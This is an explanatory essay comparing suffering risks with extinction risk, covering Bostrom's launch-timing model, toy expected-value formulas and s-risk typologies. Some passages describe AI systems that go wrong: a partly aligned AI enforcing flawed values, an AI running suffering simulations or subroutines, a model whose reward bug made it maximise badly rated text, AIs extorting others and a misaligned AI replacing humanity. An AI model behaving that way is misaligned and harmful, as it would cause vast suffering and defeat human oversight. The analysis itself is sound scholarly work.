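*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about Bostrom's paper, lists the neglect of "s-risks worse than extinction" among the paper's biggest weaknesses. It suggests that Bostrom would class these risks as arcane, his label for matters that most educated people would find outlandish, which he sets aside for later. His list of arcane matters contains anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists), simulation theory, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, unusual decision theories, digital minds with moral status and infinite ethics, but not servitude or torture. Story's virtual world might belong on the list because its residents are digital, but a prison full of human beings doesn't. One reader wrote that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane" and "occur every day."

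Bostrom treats tyranny as an ordinary risk when he discusses how a pause in AI development could backfire. He lists AI-assisted coups, the concentration of power, and a strong control apparatus that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. If these risks are ordinary enough to count against a pause, they should also count against a launch. The forum post suggests that the public would easily understand the danger if someone described it as the permanent, total victory of their political enemies, though it grants that this isn't the worst kind of s-risk.

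Such an outcome might be too small to count as an s-risk, even if it affected all eight billion people now alive. But Bostrom asks what would be best for those people, and for them the outcome would clearly be worse than a quick death.

They also couldn't opt out of the launch of a superintelligence, whereas anyone who fears that cryonics could trap them can choose cremation. Häggström says he doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to the kind that offers people radical life extension while imposing a 95% chance that everyone dies. The possibility of a trap strengthens his demand for consent, because people may disagree even more about fates worse than death than about death.

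Some of Bostrom's readers would prefer progress in cryonics, which risks only the lives of those who sign up. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. He thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that very few sign up. The Cryonics Society reports that Zeleznikow-Johnston has proposed brain preservation partly to reduce the pressure on society to rush, since dying people would have a plausible way to reach future medicine. Those who chose preservation would be exposing only themselves to the traps Story describes.

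### Adding a trap to the calculation

Bostrom's basic rule says that a launch is worthwhile if it raises life expectancy above 40 years. It's easy to add a trap to this rule. Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and s the chance that it puts people in a trap. The trap lasts L years at a quality weight of −k, so that each year in it cancels k years of full health. Everyone else lives for 1,400 years at a weight of 1, and life without a launch also has a weight of 1. Launching is then better if

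(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × k × L > 40

Suppose that x is 10%. The condition becomes

s < 1,220 ÷ (1,400 + k × L)

The table shows the highest chance of a trap at which launching is still the better choice. It illustrates how the calculation works and does not estimate any real risk.

| How bad each year in the trap is | Trap lasts 40 years | Trap lasts 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels 1 good year (k = 1) | 85% | 44% |
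| Cancels 10 good years (k = 10) | 68% | 8% |
| Cancels 100 good years (k = 100) | 23% | 0.9% |

If the trap ends after an ordinary lifetime, Bostrom's conclusion still holds in most cases, because the 1,400 possible good years can outweigh it. If the trap lasts as long as the good life would have, the limit falls sharply. One percentage point of trap risk then does as much damage as 11 points of extinction risk at k = 10, and as much as 101 points at k = 100.

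In Bostrom's original rule, the acceptable risk of extinction approaches 100% as the lifespan after launch grows. Here, if a trap lasts as long as the extended life, the acceptable risk can never exceed 0.9 ÷ (1 + k), however long people live. With k = 10, that ceiling is 8.2%, barely more than the 7.9% for lives of 1,400 years. The same medicine lengthens both good and bad lives, so the result depends on how bad the bad ones are.

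The risk of a trap also changes the best time to launch. With an extinction risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's timing model is about eight months. Adding a 5% chance of a trap that lasts 1,400 years at k = 10 raises it to about 13 years if waiting reduces this chance at the same rate as the extinction risk. If waiting doesn't reduce the chance of a trap at all, the best wait is still more than eight years, because that chance makes a launch worth less, so people who die before it lose less.

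These calculations depend heavily on k, which nobody has measured. Someone who would not accept a year of torture for any number of good years would reject a launch with any chance of a trap, if refusing carried no such chance. The calculations also give a year in the distant future the same weight as next year, while someone who discounts the future would give it less.

The formula is also not especially cautious. If s is the share of people who are trapped, rather than the chance that everyone is, the 8% limit would allow a launch that condemned more than 600 million people to 1,400 years of misery each. Many people would reject that exchange no matter how much everyone else gained.

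### Risks that everyone already runs

One reply to Story is that his argument would also apply to ordinary life. Anyone alive today could suffer a brain injury, develop dementia or fall into the hands of a cruel government, and then be unable to die. The opening post of *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* concedes that nobody can reduce this risk to zero, for the frozen or for the living. Defenders of cryonics go further and argue that if a tiny chance of a fate worse than death were reason enough to refuse revival, it would also be a reason not to go on living or have children. Hardly anyone accepts that, so most people evidently tolerate small risks of this kind, and these defenders think cryonics doesn't add enough risk to deter most people.

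This is a good answer to someone who rejects cryonics merely because the risk isn't zero. But it doesn't show that people who choose cryonics have nothing to lose. Anyone who counts a remote chance of revival in favour of cryonics also has to count remote chances of disaster against it.

The comparison with ordinary life also leaves out how long a trap can last. Today's traps can be terrible, but death ends them fairly soon. Suppose that, without a launch, one person in twenty spends the last five of their 40 remaining years in a trap at a weight of −10. Including these people in the calculation above raises the tolerable chance of a 1,400-year trap only from 7.92% to 7.94%.

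People who live longer have more time to become trapped in a life worse than death. If the chance of becoming trapped is 1 in 10,000 every year, someone with today's average of 40 years left has about a 0.4% chance of it ever happening. For someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the chance is about 12%. A yearly risk that hardly anyone notices now could become one of the main dangers of a very long life, unless the world also becomes safer.

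### What a captor would gain

Another reply is that nobody would have much reason to keep unhappy people alive. A superintelligence with no interest in humans would more likely use their atoms for something else than revive them. One that needed minds for some task could presumably create new ones that didn't suffer from the work. A society that can revive the dead can also produce new people, probably at less expense.

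One commenter in the online discussion first found these scenarios absurd, but changed their mind as others suggested motives. The first frozen people to be revived would be test subjects for the technology. If copies of preserved brains became freely available, students might run them to practise programming, and search companies might make them read every page on the internet. Future people might want to punish the past for things that are now legal, such as eating meat. An AI that its makers had only partly succeeded in making friendly might care about people's condition, but not in ways they would like. The commenter still thought the chances might be very low, but no longer thought a sensible person could ignore them.

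The example of the copied brains also weakens the claim that new minds would take fewer resources. Copying an existing mind might take almost none, and the fewer it takes, the more copies there could be.

Defenders of cryonics add that refusing it would not protect anyone from a malevolent superintelligence, which could simulate every possible human mind, including those of people who had chosen cremation. But this argument applies only to the most extreme case, and it assumes that a copy of a person *is* that person. The researchers and technology companies Story describes have nothing like that power or ambition, so cremation would protect a potential customer from them.

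One reason for hope is that a society advanced enough to revive people would probably be morally advanced too. Story grants that this might be true but says nobody can be certain of it. There is also a selection effect, because a kind society might decide not to revive someone with severe brain damage, while one that wanted only the person's memories or labour would go ahead.

An AI launch is different because the people at risk are already alive. Their captor wouldn't have to revive them, only refrain from killing them. This makes it harder to judge the captor's motives by economics alone, since a ruler with vast resources could use a very small share of them to keep people alive out of habit, vanity or spite.

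People could be trapped in such lives even if no one gained from keeping them there. Story points out that the virtual world might forbid suicide for sound paternalistic reasons, which would help most residents but harm the few who would be better off dead. Bostrom includes suicidal depression among the causes of death that superintelligence could reduce, and he treats this as a reason to think that his figure of 1,400 years is conservative. Curing the depression would be a great benefit, but if the AI only made suicide impossible, life expectancy would rise just as much and people whose misery never lifted would be trapped.

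## The case for putting suffering risks ahead of extinction risks

Story wrote about individuals who might wake up in a trap, and the outcome that Bostrom's readers feared would involve at most the eight billion people now alive. Researchers who study s-risks consider far larger populations. With enough people, a future could go well for nearly everyone in it and still contain more misery than all of history. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in hellish conditions, that star would have ten trillion sufferers, over a thousand times the number of people on Earth.

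In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor conclude that anyone whose main moral concern is suffering should address s-risks before extinction risks. Sotala and Gloor claim only that the two deserve comparable effort.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

When Bostrom first sorted risks by scope and severity in 2002, he treated death as the most severe thing that could happen to anyone. In 2013 he added a "hellish" level but listed no outcomes under it, and Sotala and Gloor fill in the missing column:

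| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Hellish conditions for everyone |
| **Personal** | Theft of a car | Death | Long torture, then death |

They argue by analogy that if one person's life can be worse than death, as patients who choose euthanasia evidently judge, then the survival of a civilisation in which most people live like that can be worse than extinction.

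The extra column also revives a rule that Bostrom had dismissed. The "maximin" rule tells people to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Bostrom took extinction to be the worst outcome, so he thought the rule would have people act as if it were coming anyway and "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and that maximin tells people to steer clear of those. They allow that there may be other reasons to reject the rule. (One is that it ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of hell would override everything else.)

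The length of a life belongs on the severity axis rather than the axis that counts victims, since 1,400 years of torture are worse for the victim than 40. Longer lives multiply total suffering just as larger populations do, but the astronomical totals in this literature come almost entirely from the number of victims. 1,400 years is only 35 times what the average person has left today, while 10²⁵ minds would be about a million billion times today's population.

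### Competing definitions

Sotala and Gloor measure an s-risk against past suffering on Earth, while Althaus and Gloor require the suffering to be significant relative to all the future suffering that people can expect to influence. The two definitions diverge if the future is enormous. An event that doubled all the suffering in Earth's history would be trivial by the second definition if a trillion times as much was already expected.

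Neither definition requires that suffering outweigh happiness. Althaus and Gloor would count an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, people often use the term more narrowly, to mean outcomes worse than human extinction. Someone could consistently think that an s-risk in the first sense is likely and that one in this narrower sense is very unlikely.

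Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering" outcome, some fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In a "net suffering" outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point. In a "pan-generational net suffering" outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy across all the people who will ever live.

Counting people, as these categories do, can mislead when some live much longer than others. Suppose 60 people live happily for 40 years each and 40 people live miserably for 1,400 years each. Most of these people are happy, but together they live 2,400 happy years and 56,000 miserable ones. Counting years makes more sense once life extension is available only to some people, or to captors who choose whom to keep alive.

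### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk arises when the most efficient way to reach a goal causes a great deal of suffering as a by-product, and the people or machines in charge won't accept a less efficient but kinder one. Factory farming works like this today, though Baumann says it is too small to be an s-risk. His AI example is a system that runs vast numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology. If the simulated people are conscious, they may suffer.

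Longer lives add almost nothing to this kind of risk. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated people "mind crime". He imagines an AI that destroys them when it has finished studying them, so each victim might exist only briefly. Sotala and Gloor also quote his description of a digital worker whose labour feels like running uphill on a treadmill, and whose next break, 49 years away, will also be its death. That worker would be better off with a shorter life, but an owner could get the same work, and cause the same total suffering, from a series of short-lived copies.

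An agential s-risk comes from someone who means to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could cause one, and so could an AI that tried to extort another by threatening to create suffering minds. Sadists may be rare, but DiGiovanni points out that many ordinary people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A ruler who shared that view could act on it for a very long time.

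Longer lives matter most in a scenario Sotala and Gloor describe, in which a civilisation keeps criminals and other "undesirables" alive indefinitely in order to torture them. But if a dictator tortured a million prisoners for 1,400 years each, the total would be 1.4 billion person-years of suffering, less than a fifth of the eight billion person-years humanity lives through every year. An s-risk would need far more victims, and they would most likely be digital minds.

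A natural s-risk is one that no agent causes. Baumann's example is wild animals on many planets suffering from hunger, disease and predators. AI could matter only through a failure to help, for instance if a civilisation with superintelligence could relieve the animals' suffering but preferred to leave nature alone. (If the civilisation spread the animals itself, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental.) The scale of the suffering would come from the number of animals, since human life extension would neither benefit them nor make them suffer more. Baumann worries least about this kind of s-risk, partly because nobody has observed any alien life. DiGiovanni is less reassured, since the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life, and animals on them would send no signals.

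### Superintelligence as a cause or a cure

Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could either prevent astronomical suffering or cause it. Their case that it could prevent suffering starts with what might happen without it. Bostrom had argued that a civilisation able to settle space could also make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that people often fail to use such abilities. In 2017, they note, some 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Competition can also force everyone into a result nobody wants. If anxious or unhappy digital workers were more productive than contented ones, firms that used contented ones would go out of business.

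A superintelligence with the right values could end destructive competition and protect minds that have no power of their own if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world order. Sotala and Gloor think a singleton is unlikely to arise soon without a superintelligence, for example through a world government.

They also report reasons to think things might go well without one. Ben West has argued that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells were cheaper. Carl Shulman has argued that even a slight preference for happiness over suffering could lead future civilisations to produce more happiness. These are good arguments against expecting a future with more suffering than happiness, but they do less to rule out a mostly happy future that still contains an enormous amount of suffering.

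The same superintelligence could cause suffering in three ways, including mind crime and "suffering subroutines", which are worker programs that learn through something like pain. Pain evolved because it helps guide behaviour, and an AI might use it for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor add that such workers might not get pleasure in return. On one psychological theory, fear and anger prompt specific reactions, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build a person's skills and resources. An AI that needed obedient workers would therefore have less reason to make them capable of joy.

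The last way is a "flawed realization" of human values, in which the AI gets them mostly right but makes a disastrous mistake. Sotala and Gloor mention the Victorians who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned values like that could enforce them everywhere. A near miss could be worse than a complete failure, because an AI indifferent to minds has no particular reason to make them suffer. DiGiovanni cites a small real case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

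It is unclear whether work on AI alignment reduces s-risks overall. Sotala and Gloor expect that it generally does, because most people don't want astronomical suffering and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it. DiGiovanni is more doubtful, partly because better alignment could make near misses more common and, as Bostrom's reader feared, would also serve malevolent rulers.

In one scenario, Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that cares only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs. Such an AI could cure ageing, relieve the woman's nerve pain and give eight billion people 1,400 healthy years each by running vast numbers of suffering subroutines. In his case for an early launch, Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves out digital minds, so this outcome would be a complete success by his calculation even though an s-risk had come true.

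### Comparing three futures

A sensible choice of which risks to work on depends on how bad each outcome would be, judged by its scope and severity, but also on how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already trying. In the Foundational Research Institute talk, Max Daniel rejects the argument that people should work on preventing s-risks simply because s-risks are the worst risks.

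| Future | Probability | Scale | Severity | How far action can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20% within three decades | Everyone alive, plus the loss of everyone who might have followed | Terminal | The technical problem is hard, and more people work on it |
| Survival with vast unresolved suffering | No reliable figure | Possibly far more beings than have ever lived | Hellish for those who suffer | Few people work on it, and results are hard to foresee |
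| Survival with flourishing | The remainder, apart from futures in between | Possibly just as large | None: lives are good | Many things have to go right |

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes Althaus's suggestion for combining a person's values with their expectations about the future. Let N be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, and let E be the expected amount of future suffering divided by the expected amount of future happiness. Survival is good in expectation if N × E is less than 1. If the future is expected to contain a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, E is 0.01. Someone who weighs the two equally (N = 1) gets 0.01 for N × E and should want humanity to survive, while someone who sets N at 1,000 gets 10 and should fear that survival will do more harm than good.

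Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, "plausibly quite a bit" more, if extreme forms of each count equally. Some prominent figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, privately told them the ratio was a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think this is much too high. They point out that a few unlikely but wonderful scenarios account for most of the expected happiness, so a typical future could be much worse than the average one.

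The formula says whether survival is good, but not whether the next year of somebody's work should go to extinction or to s-risks. An invented example shows what else matters. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, the chance of an s-risk coming true is 1%, and the other 79% is flourishing. Let flourishing be worth 1, extinction 0 and the s-risk −k. Cutting the extinction risk by a tenth moves two percentage points into survival, which turns out well 79 times in 80. The gain is

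0.02 × (79 − k)/80

Cutting the s-risk by a tenth turns 0.1 percentage points of disaster into flourishing, for a gain of

0.001 × (1 + k)

Suppose an s-risk is k times as bad as flourishing is good. Cutting extinction risk by a tenth and cutting the s-risk by a tenth do equal good when k is 15, and cutting the s-risk does more good when k is higher. Preventing extinction becomes harmful only when k exceeds 79. If the chance of an s-risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even point rises from 15 to 159. But if the effort that cuts extinction risk by a tenth could cut a 1% s-risk in half, the break-even point falls to about 2.8.

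S-risk researchers think this last possibility is realistic. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, so the easiest and most useful work may still be undone. Althaus and Gloor add that avoiding the worst futures takes less precision than creating a utopia. Reducing s-risks and preventing extinction can also require different work. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligence that shuts itself down after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering that depended on it. Disaster shelters, in contrast, might help humanity survive without making its future any better.

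### What the moral premises add

The value of k depends partly on facts, such as how many beings would suffer and how badly. It also depends on two moral premises. Writers on s-risks often hold both, but either can be true without the other.

One premise is that severe suffering weighs more than an equal amount of happiness. Many people feel that no pleasure enjoyed by others could justify torturing someone. Prioritarians reach a similar conclusion because they think that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Some philosophers go further and say that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

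The other premise is that creating happy beings isn't urgent, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, whereas someone who exists in misery has grounds for complaint. On this view, a galaxy full of suffering would be a tragedy, but an empty one would not. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that this is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Philosophers who have done so tend to conclude that adding a new life is neutral at best, and bad if it contains any suffering at all, which most people find hard to believe.

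S-risks are still worth preventing even if we reject both premises. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally and count everyone who might exist, would consider a future in which suffering outweighs happiness for all time worse than extinction. But they could accept astronomical suffering if it came with even more happiness, and whether they should work on s-risks first depends on a calculation like the one in the example above.

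The first premise alone raises k but leaves the value of flourishing unchanged, so survival can still come first if the future looks happy enough. The second premise has a larger effect, because if new happy beings add nothing, the main benefit of survival is what living people gain from it. Even if all eight billion of them get 1,400 excellent years, the total is about 11 trillion good years. The ten trillion sufferers around a single star would cancel this in little more than a year, if each of their years is as bad as each of those years is good. At that scale, s-risks dominate even if suffering gets no extra weight.

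The second premise differs from Bostrom's person-affecting view, which gives no weight to *any* beings who don't exist yet, including those whose lives would be miserable. Anyone who holds that view strictly has little reason to worry about most s-risks, but still has good reason to worry about what might happen to people now alive.

For a single long life, by contrast, the second premise is irrelevant because the person already exists, and the first can determine whether extending the life is good. The pleasant life with 0.9 of good and 0.3 of suffering in each year came out well when the two counted equally. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, each year comes to −0.3, so 40 years total −12 and 1,400 years total −420. Life extension would then be very bad for this person, even though they enjoy every century of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives all suffering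 extra weight, but less so for those who give extra weight only to intense suffering, since a pleasant life may contain hardly any.

People who are unsure about both premises may still have a reason to work on s-risks. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but DiGiovanni argues that severe suffering is bad under most of them, so preventing it is fairly likely to be good even if we don't know which view is right.

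### How likely s-risks are

The published estimates are personal judgements, and most don't include a number. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019) gives a probability of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces. He reached this figure by considering ways colonisation could reduce suffering and finding, for most of them, other ways it would increase suffering. The figure assumes that colonisation happens and ignores happiness, so someone could accept it and still expect a wonderful future.

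In 2017, Sotala and Gloor called s-risks comparable in probability to extinction, and Daniel said they were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Both based this on a survey of possible routes to astronomical suffering, without assigning a probability to each. Later writers sound more cautious. DiGiovanni, in a guide that cites work from 2023, says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. 80,000 Hours, in an undated profile, guesses the same of outcomes worse than extinction but says it doesn't know. Part of the difference is definitional, since the earlier writers included futures with astronomical suffering and even more happiness.

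The main argument for taking the probability of an s-risk seriously is that many routes lead to one, and any of them would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give almost a 10% chance that at least one comes true. Althaus and Gloor cite psychological research which found that people underestimate such combined chances, and sometimes even judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. But the routes to an s-risk are not independent. Most require conscious machines, so they would all be ruled out if conscious machines are impossible, and many also require superintelligence or the settlement of space. Even ten independent routes would give only about a 0.1% chance if each had a chance of 0.01%.

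Some people dismiss the subject as absurd. Daniel replies that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate anything without a precedent. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, because s-risks follow from technologies that many researchers already expect for other reasons. That shows the probability of s-risks isn't zero, but not that it is high enough to compete with a 10% or 20% chance of extinction.

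Others object that a universe full of suffering is so specific an outcome that somebody would have to want it. Daniel agrees that hardly anyone would, but thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for only a small part of the danger. Nobody set up factory farms out of hatred for chickens, and most wars don't start because someone values pain. The first conscious AIs might suffer without anyone noticing if they had no way to tell people.

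Each side can accuse the other of bias. Althaus and Gloor suspect that optimists avoid thinking about horrors and believe what they would like to be true. But people who spend their careers looking for ways the future could go wrong will find many, and may come to think of them as likely. Baumann warns of this danger and keeps his own examples short for that reason. He thinks they may cover only a small fraction of s-risks, and that the rest may be things nobody has thought of.

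DiGiovanni takes seriously the objection that nobody can predict how an action today will affect suffering in the distant future. His best answer is to look for near-term events after which the world would be hard to change, such as the creation of an AI that can protect its own goals. People would then need to predict only which lasting state they were pushing the world towards. That is easier than predicting the next million years, but they would still have to guess which states are more prone to s-risks.

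### Why s-risk researchers don't welcome extinction

If the future might contain astronomical suffering, extinction could seem like a safe way to avoid it. Althaus and Gloor accept part of this reasoning. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, and say the tickets become less attractive the more a person cares about suffering. For someone whose N × E is above 1, preventing extinction does harm in expectation, and the formula does not distinguish between failing to prevent extinction and causing it.

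These writers still recommend cooperating with people who want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor say that values differ, that other views are often legitimate, and that people who worry about s-risks should address what could go wrong instead of fighting efforts to secure humanity's future. Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering, but would let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards. DiGiovanni illustrates the reasoning with one group that lobbies for space exploration and another that lobbies against it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money, and they could have done better by agreeing to settle space more carefully.

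Killing people is also wrong on most of the moral views these writers draw on. Sotala and Gloor point out that someone can see no urgency in creating happy people and still think it bad to kill anyone who wants to live. That objection applies to all eight billion people now alive, many of whom would also lose the centuries of life Bostrom hopes they will have. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering can't appeal to this objection directly, but they could be wrong about ethics, and if they are, extinction can't be undone.

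Human extinction would not reliably prevent s-risks either. An AI that killed everyone could go on to settle space, build suffering subroutines and run simulations. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) add in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that another species on Earth or an alien civilisation might spread through space in humanity's place, possibly with worse results. Althaus and Gloor think a catastrophe short of extinction could also increase s-risks, because the survivors might rebuild civilisation with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

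## The case for putting survival first

Most people who would put preventing extinction first accept that the future could contain terrible suffering, but they expect it to contain much more happiness. On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, the amount of happiness at stake is enormous.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the classic version of this argument more than twenty years before he made the person-affecting case for an early launch. Stars give off energy that now goes to waste but that an advanced civilisation could use to support life. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at a time, and every second's delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. With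 digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his later person-affecting model, with a starting risk of 20%, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months.

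On the impersonal view, it hardly matters how long any one person lives. Biological humans filling a supercluster would together live more years in a hundredth of a second than everyone now alive would if they each got 1,400 years. A population of short-lived people who keep replacing one another would be about as good as an equally large population that never ages, provided their years were equally happy.

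Bostrom's argument requires that the value of lives adds up across people and over time, without heavy discounting of the future. It also requires that future lives are worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that even today's lives are worth living.

He concludes that utilitarians should minimise *existential* risk, not just the risk of extinction. The rule therefore already requires people to prevent a permanent worldwide tyranny, but not a future in which vast suffering accompanies even greater happiness.

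Some philosophers want to prevent extinction for reasons other than the happiness of future people. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes recent theories that also appeal to the value of humanity itself, such as its "final" value (its value for its own sake). That value is a reason to want humanity to survive even if the future is no happier than the present, though it would be an odd reason to prolong a future of misery.

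### Whether future people will want good things

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz test the assumption that the future will be worth having. They begin by imagining today's world spread across space, and can't tell whether that would be good. For every human there are about 10,000 other vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, many of which may have bad lives. In their model, settling space is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

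Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a clearer answer by asking what powerful future agents will want. Those agents might want what we would want after long reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the exact opposite is very unlikely because there are so many other things to want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, for example, would be indifferent to happy lives rather than opposed to them.

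Agents who shared our values could deliberately create huge numbers of happy minds. Indifferent agents would cause suffering mostly as a by-product, for example in digital workers designed to be productive rather than to suffer. With the same resources, minds designed for happiness should produce far more happiness than those workers would produce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument can therefore hold even if most futures aren't good, as long as the good ones contain more net happiness than the bad ones contain net suffering.

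They also point out that societies usually have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. If 5% of a population wanted some group to suffer and 95% objected, the majority could pass laws that stopped most of the harm. This makes sadism less worrying, but it does little for victims the majority ignores, such as animals in factory farms.

In a reply to their article, DiGiovanni notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of what later happened to farm animals. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with animals.

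He also thinks good futures may be harder to achieve than bad ones. Many people believe a really good future needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else besides pleasure, and that leaving out any of these would make it much worse. Suffering is simpler, since a world containing only intense physical pain would be terrible. Most failed attempts at utopia could therefore miss nearly all the value and still contain a lot of suffering.

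Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an argument that competition will favour patient agents, and that these agents are more likely to be altruists, because selfish people have less reason to plan for a future they won't live to see. DiGiovanni answers that a megalomaniac dictator with access to life extension could be both selfish and patient.

DiGiovanni's deepest disagreement is about values. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world full of extremely happy people who never suffer would be worse than one where an even larger number of people are in pure agony, so long as the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. DiGiovanni would avoid it by holding that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. He grants that this view also has implausible implications, but thinks the alternatives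 are no easier to accept and that people should be much less sure of them.

### The break-even sum

Let p(good) be the chance that survival leads to a good future and p(bad) the chance that it leads to a bad one. G is how much more happiness than suffering the good future contains, and B is how much more suffering than happiness the bad one contains. The extra weight on suffering is w, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally. If extinction counts as zero, survival is good in expectation when

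p(good) × G > w × p(bad) × B

This is Althaus's N × E test with the expected amounts broken down into chances and sizes.

Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 50% chance of a good future, a 5% chance of a bad one and a 45% chance of something close to neutral. If the good future would contain as much happiness as the bad one would contain suffering, survival is good as long as suffering gets less than ten times the weight of happiness. If the bad future would instead contain ten times as much suffering, people who weigh the two equally would be indifferent to extinction, and anyone who gave suffering even slightly more weight should expect survival to do more harm than good.

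The table shows the highest value of w at which survival breaks even, with the chance of a good future fixed at 50%. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Chance of a bad future | B is a tenth of G | B equals G | B is ten times G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

Nobody can measure B and G, and people with identical moral views can reach opposite conclusions because they estimate them differently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about by-products suggests that B is smaller than G. They also discuss a reason to expect the reverse, at least in animals. A single injury can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal can raise that chance nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pain more intense than the greatest pleasure. Engineers who design digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

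The ratio becomes extreme if there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supposes that a happy and peaceful civilisation of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them to create suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of such a future were more than about one in 10²². The essay presents this as a problem for people who defend the survival-first view by saying that a fairly good future is good enough.

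Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering has an infinite w, so they fail the test if there is any chance of a bad future. Whether they should prefer extinction still depends on what happens after humans are gone.

### What extinction would leave behind

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that humans might relieve suffering that would continue without them, among wild animals on Earth or undiscovered beings elsewhere. Their rough estimate, which they call a set of wild guesses, assumes a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would want to help, in which case altruistic agents would spend a quarter of their efforts on relieving suffering. It also assumes that future agents put 40 times as much effort into helping others as into deliberately harming them. For every 100 units of effort spent helping others, the estimate then gives about 5 units that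 relieve suffering and about 2.5 units of other effort that create it.

DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of helping to harming should be ten to one at most, partly because well-meaning people may spread life that suffers. At that ratio, about 10 units create suffering and 4.5 relieve it. The estimate changes sign at about 21 to one, and no evidence is precise enough to show whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

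DiGiovanni considers the chance to help wild animals on Earth one of the strongest reasons for anyone who cares mainly about suffering to want humans to survive. But he expects conservationists to resist interference with nature, and humans might take animals into space. Even a one-in-a-million chance that humans would fill a million planets with wildlife adds, in expectation, as much wild-animal suffering as there is on Earth.

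Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, also replying to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, say that the kind of extinction matters. A disaster that destroyed all life on Earth would end animal suffering, while a pandemic that killed only humans would leave animals with nobody who might one day help them. A misaligned AI that replaced humanity might be conscious itself, and might create other minds that suffered or flourished.

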